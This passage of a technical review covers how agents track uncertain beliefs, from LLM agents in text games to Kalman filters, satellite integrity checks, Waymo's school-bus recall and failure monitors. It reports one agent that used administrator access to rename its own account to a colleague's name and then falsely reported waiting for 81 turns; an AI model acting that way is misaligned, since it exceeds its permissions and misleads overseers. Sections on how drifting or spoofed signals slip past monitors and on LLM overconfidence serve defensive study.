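The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three text games. These were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, which consists of simple science experiments in a ten-room house, and BabyAI, in which the agent moves through a grid it can only partly see. Each model worked with no help, with belief queries, with a tool that checks whether a proposed action is valid, or with both. The agents had 30 actions to finish a task in ALFWorld and 64 in BabyAI.

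Models given both belief queries and the validity check did better than the unaided model in every setting. Kumar and colleagues plot reward against the share of the action budget used, but their main text doesn't give single figures for the gains. Sonnet nearly reached the maximum score in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld without help, so belief queries only made it slightly faster there. In BabyAI, belief queries helped it substantially, but the validity check hardly helped, probably because Sonnet rarely attempted invalid actions.

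The researchers also compared the full belief with a plain memory, which listed what the agent had seen and marked everything else "not yet observed". The two smaller models did better with the full belief. In another test, the researchers made some locations much more likely than others. Agents given the probabilities succeeded about as often by the end as agents given only the list of possible locations, but they finished sooner.

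With ten possible places and the distribution the researchers used, the object is in the most likely place 42% of the time. Searching the places from most to least likely would take 2.9 attempts on average, compared with 5.5 in random order.

But the researchers had written the game's rules for where objects can be placed into the belief program, and the unaided models lacked those rules. In one task, Sonnet had to find an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. With only the validity check, it searched the fridge, shelves, drawers and cabinets until its actions ran out. With the belief program, which excluded the places where the game never puts eggs, Sonnet found it. The comparison with plain memory has the same flaw, since the memory left out the placement rules as well as the probabilities. The experiments therefore show that an accurate belief is useful, but not how much of the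 gain comes from tracking uncertainty. Giving the unaided model the same rules in its instructions would have separated the effect of the rules from the effect of tracking uncertainty.

### A separate module or a stronger model

Chattopadhayay and Halder make the theoretical case for a separate module, using the Belief-State Engine described in the first section. They prove that a language model given only the computed belief behaves as a policy on that belief, so the standard theory of partially observable decisions applies to it. The proof doesn't hold if the model is also given the raw history. It also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a model can receive the right probabilities and still open the wrong door.

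They also argue that models are sensitive to wording, but Song and Cai's results suggest that this matters less overall than one might expect. When Song and Cai changed the wording, names, order or format of tasks but not their substance, the distribution of error sizes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest difference between the original and altered distributions was 0.13. Individual decisions can still change while the overall distribution stays the same, so this doesn't refute the claim.

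Sonnet gained little from a separate belief in the two easier games, which is the best evidence for relying on the full history. Written reasoning also removes the theoretical limit on computing a belief from that history. But a long-running agent may have only a summary of it. BabyAI also shows that a fairly strong model can still benefit from a separate belief when it must track positions on a grid it can't fully see.

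On this evidence, a separate module is worth building when a programmer can write down the rules of the domain, such as where stock can be in a warehouse. Varied office work lacks such rules, so a strong model that reads its full history and checks the results of its actions is more practical there. None of these studies compares the two approaches on varied office work.

A compromise is to let a language model maintain the belief. *CoEx* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) splits a task into subgoals and updates a stored belief after each one. Ordinary code records locations and objects from the agent's actions and the game's responses. A language model then reviews what happened, decides whether the subgoal succeeded and notes anything unexpected. Kim and Hwang report that this agent outperformed existing designs in ALFWorld and two other sets of planning tasks and text games.

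The reviewing model can also repeat the original mistake. In Kim and Hwang's example, the stored belief marks the subgoal "navigate to the living room" as completed, and the justification next to it restates this without citing the observation that shows it. The code had separately recorded the agent's location as the living room, so the conclusion was right. Without that record, the justification would look the same whether or not the agent had arrived.

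Even an accurate module helps only if the agent consults it. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Qian and others in which agents that had a perfect simulator often didn't use it when it would have helped, or misused its output.

Separate modules can also make errors. Chattopadhayay and Halder disclose that an earlier version of their paper left the prediction step out of the algorithm. In their Tiger puzzle, listening doesn't move the tiger, so the omission does no harm until the agent opens a door. But in a file system, almost every useful command changes the state, and a module with this fault would keep its old belief as if the agent's last command had done nothing, which is the reverse of Gemini's mistake.

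## How an estimation error becomes an unsafe action

An agent needs a decision rule to turn its belief into an action. Suppose braking for nothing costs 1 unit and failing to brake for a real hazard costs 1,000. If the probability of a hazard is p, braking has an expected cost of 1 − p, and driving on has an expected cost of 1,000 × p. The two are equal at:

p = 1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

The car should therefore brake whenever it estimates the probability of a hazard at more than about one in a thousand. An error in that estimate changes the action only if it moves the estimate across this threshold.

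| Probability the evidence supports | Agent's belief | Action | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Brakes, correctly | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | Drives on, wrongly | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.002 | Brakes, wrongly | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | Drives on, wrongly | 500 |

The error in the top row is more than 100 times as large as the one below it, but it has no effect because the car brakes either way. An error that moves a belief only just across the threshold does little harm, because the two actions are almost equally good there. The most harmful errors move a belief from far above the threshold to below it, as when a tracker deletes the track of a pedestrian who is still behind a van.

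Many systems apply the threshold to a category or a distance instead of a probability. Cruise's robotaxi had one response to a frontal impact and another to a side impact, so misplacing the pedestrian turned an emergency stop into an attempt to pull over. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives an example with distances, in which a warehouse robot checks whether it has room to stop:

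stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate) + margin

A robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 m to stop, given a delay of 0.25 s, a braking rate of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m. If a pallet blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor, it should not go ahead at that speed. At 1 m/s it would need 0.76 m and could proceed. But if the robot relies on an old map that shows the aisle as clear, the planner will propose the faster route and the motor controller will accept it, even though both components are working correctly on their inputs.

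### Three ways an error grows

An error that is too small to change an action can become dangerous later. One reason is that uncertainty accumulates when no new readings arrive. The filter in the first section had a variance of 0.8 after a correction and added 1 at each step, so after n steps without a reading:

variance = 0.8 + n × 1

Suppose a car is following a cyclist at an estimated 20 m, and a gap of less than 10 m would be dangerous. Just after a reading, the typical error is 0.9 m and a dangerous gap is practically impossible. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of a dangerous gap is about 0.0007 after nine missed readings and 0.0012 after ten, which is above the braking threshold. The best estimate is still 20 m, so a car that ignored the variance would not slow down.

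Uncertainty about speed makes the variance of the position estimate grow faster, because it adds the speed variance times the square of the elapsed time. A typical speed error of 1 m/s adds 1 m² after one second and 25 m² after five.

Counting one report twice has the opposite effect and makes the agent too certain. In the obstacle example, the belief should stay at 0.667, but a copy of the first detection would raise it to 0.973, and a second copy to 0.998.

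This makes no difference to a car that brakes at a probability of 0.001, but it matters for actions that require high confidence. Suppose a software agent is deciding whether to delete a customer record that looks like a duplicate. If a wrong deletion has a loss of 9 and keeping a duplicate has a loss of 1, the agent should delete only when the probability of a duplicate is above 0.9. If two reports come from the same log and the agent treats them as independent, it will estimate the probability at 0.973 and delete the record. The correct probability is 0.667, which gives deleting an expected loss of 3 and keeping the record an expected loss of 0.67.

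For a car, the greater danger is counting the same missed detection several times. With the sensor from the first section and a 10% prior, one empty scan lowers the probability of an obstacle to 0.012, two lower it to 0.0012 and three to 0.0001, so the car can drive on after three. But if dirt on the lens hid the obstacle in the first scan, the same dirt will hide it in the next two. The probability should then stay at 0.012, about 12 times the threshold for driving on.

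An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so a wrong belief can prevent the observations that would correct it. A delivery robot that wrongly believes a corridor is open will drive there and find it blocked. If it wrongly believes the corridor is blocked, it will take another route and may never find out. Over time, most of the remaining errors on its map will be corridors wrongly marked as blocked.

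*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a software agent that got stuck in a similar way. In a simulated company, it had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed it to Alex, and waited. For its remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Waiting brought no new information, and each report added the false belief to the context again. Renaming the account also made the company's directory wrong.

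### Do errors multiply with the length of a task?

A common argument holds that agents are bound to fail at long tasks because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting all N steps right is p^N. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to make a more hopeful point. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is:

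N = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets it complete tasks ten times as long (693 steps) at the same success rate.

The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. If errors cluster, the formula can be far too pessimistic. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 100 steps each. A misunderstanding ruins every step of one task, and the other 99 go perfectly. Average accuracy per step is 99%, but 99% of the tasks also succeed. The formula is too optimistic if one mistake makes the next more likely.

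Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But without written reasoning, fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, were still free of errors by turn 15. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per turn, 86% of its runs would have been free of errors.

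The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old error carried forward did not count again. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so text length does not explain their decline.

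Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the whole history was right or wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Since leading models now reason by default, the problem is probably less severe in current agents than the 2025 results for non-reasoning models suggest.

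An old mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process a series of records and number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Around step 100, Serval raised the number in one of the model's past answers by 10. About 20 steps later, the count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs, although the model had added one correctly each time. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. Under the p^N formula, such an error ends the task, but accurate information can correct it. The reminders in this test came from a program that already had the correct count, and a deployed agent rarely has such a source.

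*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on a task where a single mistake makes the result wrong. The model had to compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a 32-character code, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. If each call were 99% accurate and errors were independent, 14% of runs would succeed. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 (62%) were right, which corresponds to 99.75% accuracy per call.

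Another 71 sessions produced no code. Some were development runs that the researchers aborted. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, which corresponds to a per-call success rate of 99.2%. The errors were also far from independent. Nearly half of the 71 sessions stopped within the first 24 calls, and seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation.

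Deleting an agent's history removes both its past mistakes and the working notes it needs. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the influence of past mistakes on non-reasoning models. But Pai and Xian found that their model failed early, usually within 24 calls, unless its earlier reasoning stayed in its context.

Recent models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can build working 3D worlds in code. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The decline does not prove that errors compounded, because a 13-step world may also be harder to build at every step.

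How much errors compound depends heavily on how often the agent corrects them. In a simple model by Wang, Wen and colleagues, an agent makes an error in 3% of steps, and each uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing an irreversible failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without such a failure. If the agent has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, about 60% do.

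Real agents that fail seem to recover poorly from errors. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the error that led to the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 of these runs, evidence of the error appeared before the end, but the agents acted on it in only seven. When they changed their plans, they typically chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Claude, an AI model, made these judgments, and no person checked a sample of them. The study also includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents make a similar error and recover.

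### Waymo's school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to an error about what other vehicles intended to do.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no known trouble around stopped school buses until Waymo released new software on August 20, 2025, and installed it widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. A car waiting for a school bus then sometimes inferred that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm extended.

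In the incident that prompted the first federal investigation, a robotaxi stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it. According to NHTSA, the robotaxi passed close to students getting off and then passed the extended stop arm.

In the behaviour Waymo describes, the car wrongly estimated that it was in the way, and the software ranked clearing the way above staying put. That ranking was itself unsafe, because a driver must wait for a school bus with flashing lights even when the car is blocking it. The flaw had apparently stayed hidden because the old prediction method rarely concluded that the car was in the way at a school-bus stop. Suppose the software moves the car when the estimated probability of blocking a bus is above 0.5. If an update raises a typical estimate from 0.3 to 0.6, the car will start to move even though nobody has changed the decision rule.

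Waymo's remedy changed the ranking so that the car no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. This change protects children even if the estimate is wrong again. The filing mentions other improvements around school buses but doesn't say whether Waymo also corrected the prediction method.

The first known event was on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October, and the company installed the fix between November 5 and 17. On December 2, it decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, all from before the fix was complete, and no collisions.

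Incidents continued after the fix. NTSB is investigating one in Austin on January 12, 2026, and similar incidents there, including one on January 14. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (a review of whether a remedy worked) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after November 2025. The query will also look for their causes, and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

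Incidents continued after the fix, but that doesn't show the fix had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA's count may cover as many as nine months of school after it. If so, most incidents would fall after the fix even if the monthly rate had dropped by three-quarters.

The later incidents may also have other causes. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that a remote operator misidentified a school bus in at least one case and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The article cites Austin's school district for a count of 19 violations after the update, but this may be an earlier total, since in January Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the district's count for the whole school year at 20.

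### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to safety

Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars failed to detect the buses. They could therefore have achieved excellent results on a test of bus detection accuracy even while driving past the buses.

Even when the error is a missed detection, the average detection rate may not show how dangerous it is. Suppose detector A misses 20 of 1,000 objects, all of them parked cars on the far side of a divided road. Detector B misses two, both pedestrians stepping off the kerb in front of the car. B is far more dangerous, even though its detection rate is 99.8% and A's is 98%.

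Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. Their method uses a planner that assigns a probability to each place the car could be over the next few seconds. The planner runs once with the true objects in the scene and once with the detector's output. The score is the difference between the two plans, added up over the future time steps:

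PKL = Σ D(plan with true objects ‖ plan with detected objects)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two plans are identical. To simplify, suppose the planner chooses only between braking and driving on. With the true objects, it gives braking a probability of 0.9, but the detector misses a pedestrian and the probability falls to 0.1. The divergence is:

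0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76

If missing a parked car changes the probability of braking only from 0.10 to 0.11, the divergence is about 0.0005. The missed pedestrian therefore counts more than 3,000 times as much in the score, without anyone having to decide beforehand which objects matter. Philion and colleagues also showed people scenes on which their planner-based score and standard detection scores disagreed, and the people agreed with the planner-based score 79% of the time.

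The score has two weaknesses. It depends on the planner, so if the planner gives too little weight to cyclists, a detector that misses them will look safe. It also measures how much the plan changes, whether or not the change is dangerous. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there and the probability of braking rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is again 1.76, even though missing a real hazard is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, by the figures at the start of this section.

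*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) addresses this imbalance by accounting for how errors affect the planner's costs. The approach also covers predictions of other road users' behavior, which is where Waymo located its school-bus error. It still relies on the planner's costs being right. If the planner ranks clearing the way above waiting for a school bus, a score based on its costs will have the same flaw.

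### How one wrong belief spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have several software agents work together and store what they learn in a shared memory. One agent's mistake can then become a premise for all the others, which have no record of the original observation.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with teams of six agents. Over six rounds, the agents read fictional source material, some of it false, and proposed claims for the shared memory. A separate agent then answered a question using only that memory. The table combines results from four models, including Claude Opus 5.

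| What the memory contained | How the agent answered |
|---|---|
| No claims | Declined to answer every time |
| One false claim and no competing true one | Stated the false claim in 97–99% of cases |
| One false claim and a true one | Stated only the false claim in 15%, and both in 29% |
| Three or more false claims and one true one | Stated only the false claim in 42% |

The answering agent has difficulty rejecting the first false claim because it has no other information. An agent that could check the original source might do better. Models differed most when a true claim was also present. The agent then repeated the false claim, alone or alongside the true one, in 60% of cases when it ran on a small Qwen model and in 16% when it ran on Claude Opus 5.

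One safeguard is to require two independent sources before a claim enters the memory. Software that did this by filtering out near-identical copies caught exact copies. When the second source was a reworded copy of a false report, the software usually counted it as independent (the double counting described above), and the answering agent repeated the false claim in 65% to 72% of cases. Even when the software was given a correct record of which sources were copies, it accepted 95% of false claims that had a separately worded second source, because two independent sources can both be wrong.

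A rule that accepted only recent, uncontradicted claims from sources marked as authoritative did much better. The answering agent repeated false claims in 6% to 9% of all cases under this rule, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still let it answer regularly. But the figure for this rule rose to 70% when a reworded false report carried an official label.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the agents worsened the errors by reading the memory and writing its claims back in different words. When the Claude agents could no longer read the memory, they proposed about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false claims entering it only fell from 28 to 27. The repetition had made existing errors look better supported without adding many new ones. The memory in this test accepted every claim, so repetition may do more harm where software counts supporting reports.

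False claims can also spread through messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents and modelled its spread like an infection. If each agent reads messages from k others and all are equally likely to hold the claim, their model simplifies to:

next share = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − β × s)^k]

Here s is the share of agents that currently hold the claim, β is the chance that a message from one of them persuades the reader, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. A rare claim spreads if β × k is greater than δ. For teams without a central coordinator, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With these values, in a team of five where everyone reads everyone else's messages, the share rises from 20% to 41%, 68% and then 88% over three rounds. Across the team structures they tested,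 the final share in the model was between 82% and 100%, mainly because agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it.

More capable models can also adopt other agents' errors. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), GPT-5 answered 17.6% of factual questions wrongly on its own and 41.6% after other agents gave it a false version of the facts.

Fewer connections between agents slow the spread of a false claim, but they also make the team depend more on each message. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a test by Zhou and others that introduced faults into messages between agents in 29,000 runs. Teams whose agents communicated freely still completed 53% of their tasks, while teams that passed work along a chain or through a hierarchy completed about 3%. The freely connected teams did better because the correct information could arrive by another route.

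## Detecting that the estimate is wrong

An agent can't see the true state of the world, so it can only check whether its belief agrees with other information, such as a new reading or a second sensor. A disagreement shows that something is wrong, though often not what. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the belief is right, because the belief and the other information can be wrong in the same way.

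### Testing the size of a surprise

The squared statistical distance that trackers use for gates can also test whether a Kalman filter is working properly. Engineers then call it the normalized innovation squared, which is the squared innovation divided by the innovation's expected variance. In the cyclist example, that variance is 4 + 1 = 5. If the filter's model is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, the score exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The reading of 23 m has an innovation of 3 m, so it scores 9 / 5 = 1.8 and passes. A reading of 26 m would have an innovation of 6 m, so it would score 36 / 5 = 7.2 and fail.

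A failed test doesn't show whether the reading or the prediction was wrong. The scanner may have picked up a stray reflection, the cyclist may have sped up, or the filter's variances may be too small. With a predicted variance of 0.1, even the 3 m difference between reading and prediction scores 8.2. At ten readings a second, a filter that is working correctly still fails the test about once every two seconds.

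The average score over many readings is more informative, and it should be about 1 for each quantity measured. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains that a higher average indicates that the filter is overconfident or biased, and a lower one indicates that it is too cautious.

### Why a slow drift passes

A slowly drifting sensor can pass the test every time. Each update pulls the estimate towards the faulty readings, so the next prediction already contains most of the error. Suppose the scanner overstates the distance to the cyclist by an extra 0.5 m with each reading. After 20 readings, or two seconds, the cyclist is 10 m closer than the scanner reports.

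The filter in the example soon settles at a gain of 0.62 and an innovation variance of 2.6. The drift then adds 0.5 / 0.62 = 0.8 m to each innovation. Without noise, this gives a score of 0.8² / 2.6 = 0.25, which stays constant while the distance error keeps growing. With ordinary noise added, about 8% of readings fail the test instead of 5%.

Tests over a window of readings are stricter. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes one that averages the scores of the last K readings. Chance affects a long average less than a short one, so a longer window allows a lower limit. Averaging the innovations with their signs detects drift even better, because random errors cancel and the drift does not. The table compares the two methods.

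| Readings in the window | Limit on average score | Average score with drift | Limit on average innovation | Average innovation with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 1.25 | 3.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 10 | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.0 m | 0.8 m |
| 20 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.7 m | 0.8 m |
| 100 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.3 m | 0.8 m |

On average, the drift crosses the limit on the innovations after 16 readings, when the distance estimate is off by 8 m. It crosses the limit on the scores only after nearly 100 readings, when the error is almost 50 m.

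A longer window detects slower drifts but takes longer to react to sudden ones. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats detecting unfamiliar driving scenes as the same kind of problem. It looks for the moment when a car's prediction errors start to follow a different pattern, and weighs the delay in detecting this change against the average time between false alarms.

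Many trackers estimate speed as well as position, and they can absorb sensor drift into the speed estimate. Averaging the innovations (the differences between readings and predictions) then won't reveal the drift, however long the window. If the gap to the cyclist closes by 2 m per reading but the sensor shows it closing by 1.5 m, such a tracker would settle on 1.5 m, and the innovations would go back to averaging zero.

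Gating can also bias the average score downward, because trackers often calculate it only from readings that fell inside the gate. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the size of this effect. For a position in two dimensions and a gate that admits 95% of genuine readings, the average is 1.685 instead of 2. If the tracker picks the nearer of two such readings each time, the average falls to 0.91.

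A filter that tunes itself to bring the average back up to 2 becomes overconfident. In Or's simulation, one such filter lowered its estimate of the sensor's noise variance to 80% of the true value, so it rejected more genuine readings. Comparing the average with 1.685 instead kept the noise estimate close to the true value. The readings that the gate rejects are also worth counting. At Dhahran, the Patriot's computer discarded the signals that would have exposed its clock error.

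### Cross-checks in satellite navigation

A second sensor can reveal drift that the first one doesn't show. Satellite navigation has a well-developed version of this check, which also quantifies the errors it might miss. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses any additional satellites to look for a bad signal. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) distinguishes two forms of RAIM. One tests how badly each signal fits the calculated position, much like the innovation test. The other, called solution separation, recalculates the position without the suspect signal and measures how far the position moves.

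*Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) describes a later version of solution separation that computes a test statistic, a threshold and a protection level, which is a bound on the position error. Suppose, for example, that five independent sources measure a car's position along a road, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, and report 99, 100, 100, 101 and 110 m. The average is 102 m with all five sources and 100 m without the last, a separation of 2 m. Leaving out any other source moves the average by at most 0.75 m.

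If no source is faulty, the separation has a standard deviation of √(1/4 − 1/5) = 0.22 m. Keeping false alarms to one in 100,000 across all five tests requires a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, or 1.06 m. Only the fifth source's separation exceeds this threshold, so the receiver drops that source.

Had the fifth source been only 5 m too high, it would have moved the average by 1 m and passed. The receiver can still bound the damage. If one source is faulty, the other four are sound, and the full average must lie within 1.06 m of theirs or the test would have failed. The remaining uncertainty is the ordinary error of those four:

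protection level = threshold + multiplier × standard deviation of the remaining sources' average

The multiplier depends on how much risk the user accepts. Suppose the permitted chance of the error exceeding the bound is one in 10 million, and each source has a one in 100,000 chance of a fault. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) divides the permitted risk equally among the possible cases. There are six here, including the one with no fault, so each gets one in 60 million. Since each fault is rare, the bound may fail one time in 600 when that fault occurs. That corresponds to 3.14 standard deviations and a bound of 1.06 + 3.14 × 0.5 = 2.6 m. The case with no fault gives 2.5 m, so the protection level is the larger figure, 2.6 m.

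If buildings block two of the five sources, the same calculation gives 4.0 m. A car that needs its position to within 3 m should then stop relying on the estimate, even if the three remaining sources agree perfectly, because their agreement no longer rules out an error larger than 3 m.

The bound holds only for the faults on the list used to compute it. The example assumes that sources fail one at a time, which was not true of the frozen sensors on the Airbus from Bilbao. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) also tests for a fault shared by a whole constellation, such as GPS, by leaving out all its satellites. But if an attacker broadcasts counterfeit signals that all fit the same wrong position, every subset gives that position and the separation is zero.

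### Monitors that learn what is normal

Nobody can write down the expected variance of a camera image, so engineers train monitors on examples of normal operation. One approach uses a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current state and the agent's action. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) measures surprise as the gap between the state the model predicted and the state it estimates after receiving the new image. The method raises an alarm if that gap is larger than the improvement the image alone would give over having no information.

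This rule needs no hand-set threshold, but it does not guarantee a particular error rate. It relies on the world model having learned what is normal. The version published in 2025 had a false-alarm rate of 1% or less in every unchanged environment tested, while an earlier method had rates of 17% to 43% on four Atari games.

The monitor detects some changes much better than others. The AUC is the probability that it scores a changed situation higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance level. The AUC was at least 0.99 when cars in a game became invisible. When the researchers altered the damping in a simulated four-legged robot's movements, it was 0.51, and the alarm came about 100 steps late.

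A monitor can also raise a false alarm when a situation is unfamiliar but nothing has changed. One agent had always crossed a room from left to right, so the monitor flagged the back of an open door as a change. Training the agent to cross from both sides raised the monitor's accuracy in that test from 49% to 91%.

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use surprise to decide which sensors to ignore. In simulated driving, their agent uses whichever set of sensors produces the least surprise in the world model. This kept performance up when noise corrupted several sensors, but at least one sensor stayed clean in every test. The method also favours sensors that agree with the current belief, so if that belief is wrong, the agent may ignore a sensor that is right.

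Detectors of unfamiliar inputs check only whether an image resembles the training data. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether this reveals when a camera system has missed a person. The system found 64.3% of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. Three standard detectors, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised this only to about 65% in the images they accepted, presumably because most of the missed people were in familiar-looking scenes.

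The researchers trained their own monitor on examples of missed people. It compares the camera system's internal features with those of a general-purpose image model and treats a mismatch as a warning. In the images the monitor accepted, the camera system found 84.5% of the people. The threshold's 5% false-alarm rate applies only to images like those used to set it. With the same threshold on six kinds of unusual image, such as cartoons and sketches, the system found only 34.2% of the people on average. In rain, snow and fog, the most relevant kind for a car, it found 71.4%, compared with 67% to 68% for the standard detectors.

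### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can turn any of these scores into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) does this with only 19 successful runs of each task, setting the threshold at the highest score seen in any of them. The next successful run's peak score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it comes first and causes a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%.

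The guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the researchers might have recorded. For any one set, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true rate is above 10%. The rate also applies to whole runs, so a robot that makes 200 successful runs a day would raise about ten false alarms a day. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, so a monitor that raised the alarm at random in 5% of runs would satisfy it.

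*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) shows that catching more failures can mean raising more false alarms. It combines two monitors, one for the robot's observations and one for its actions. When both had to raise the alarm, they caught 91% of failures. When either was enough, they caught every failure but very often raised false alarms. Requiring both preserves the false-alarm guarantee, because the pair can't raise more false alarms than either monitor alone.

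The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which here means that the new run could have come at any position among the recorded ones. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, note that consecutive readings within a run violate this assumption, so they reduce each run to a single number. Their monitor detected 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method. But they warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings break the assumption after deployment, and these are among the conditions a monitor most needs to catch.

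Other work relaxes the assumption in practice. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies thresholds to tasks absent from the calibration data. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits a correction for small samples and calls its false-alarm level approximate. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) finds that when a monitor shares its scores with a model that keeps learning after deployment, the scores may no longer be exchangeable, because each one depends on earlier ones.

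### Asking the agent

A language-model agent can state its confidence in words, so the easiest way to monitor it is to ask how confident it is. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began and again after reading the finished code. In a third condition, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure.

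| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the work | AUC before | AUC after | AUC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is a smaller problem than the low AUC because it is easier to fix. An operator who knows about it can scale the estimates down. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If GPT-5.2 Codex had answered 35% every time, its confidence would have matched its success rate, but nobody could have used the estimates to decide which code to review.

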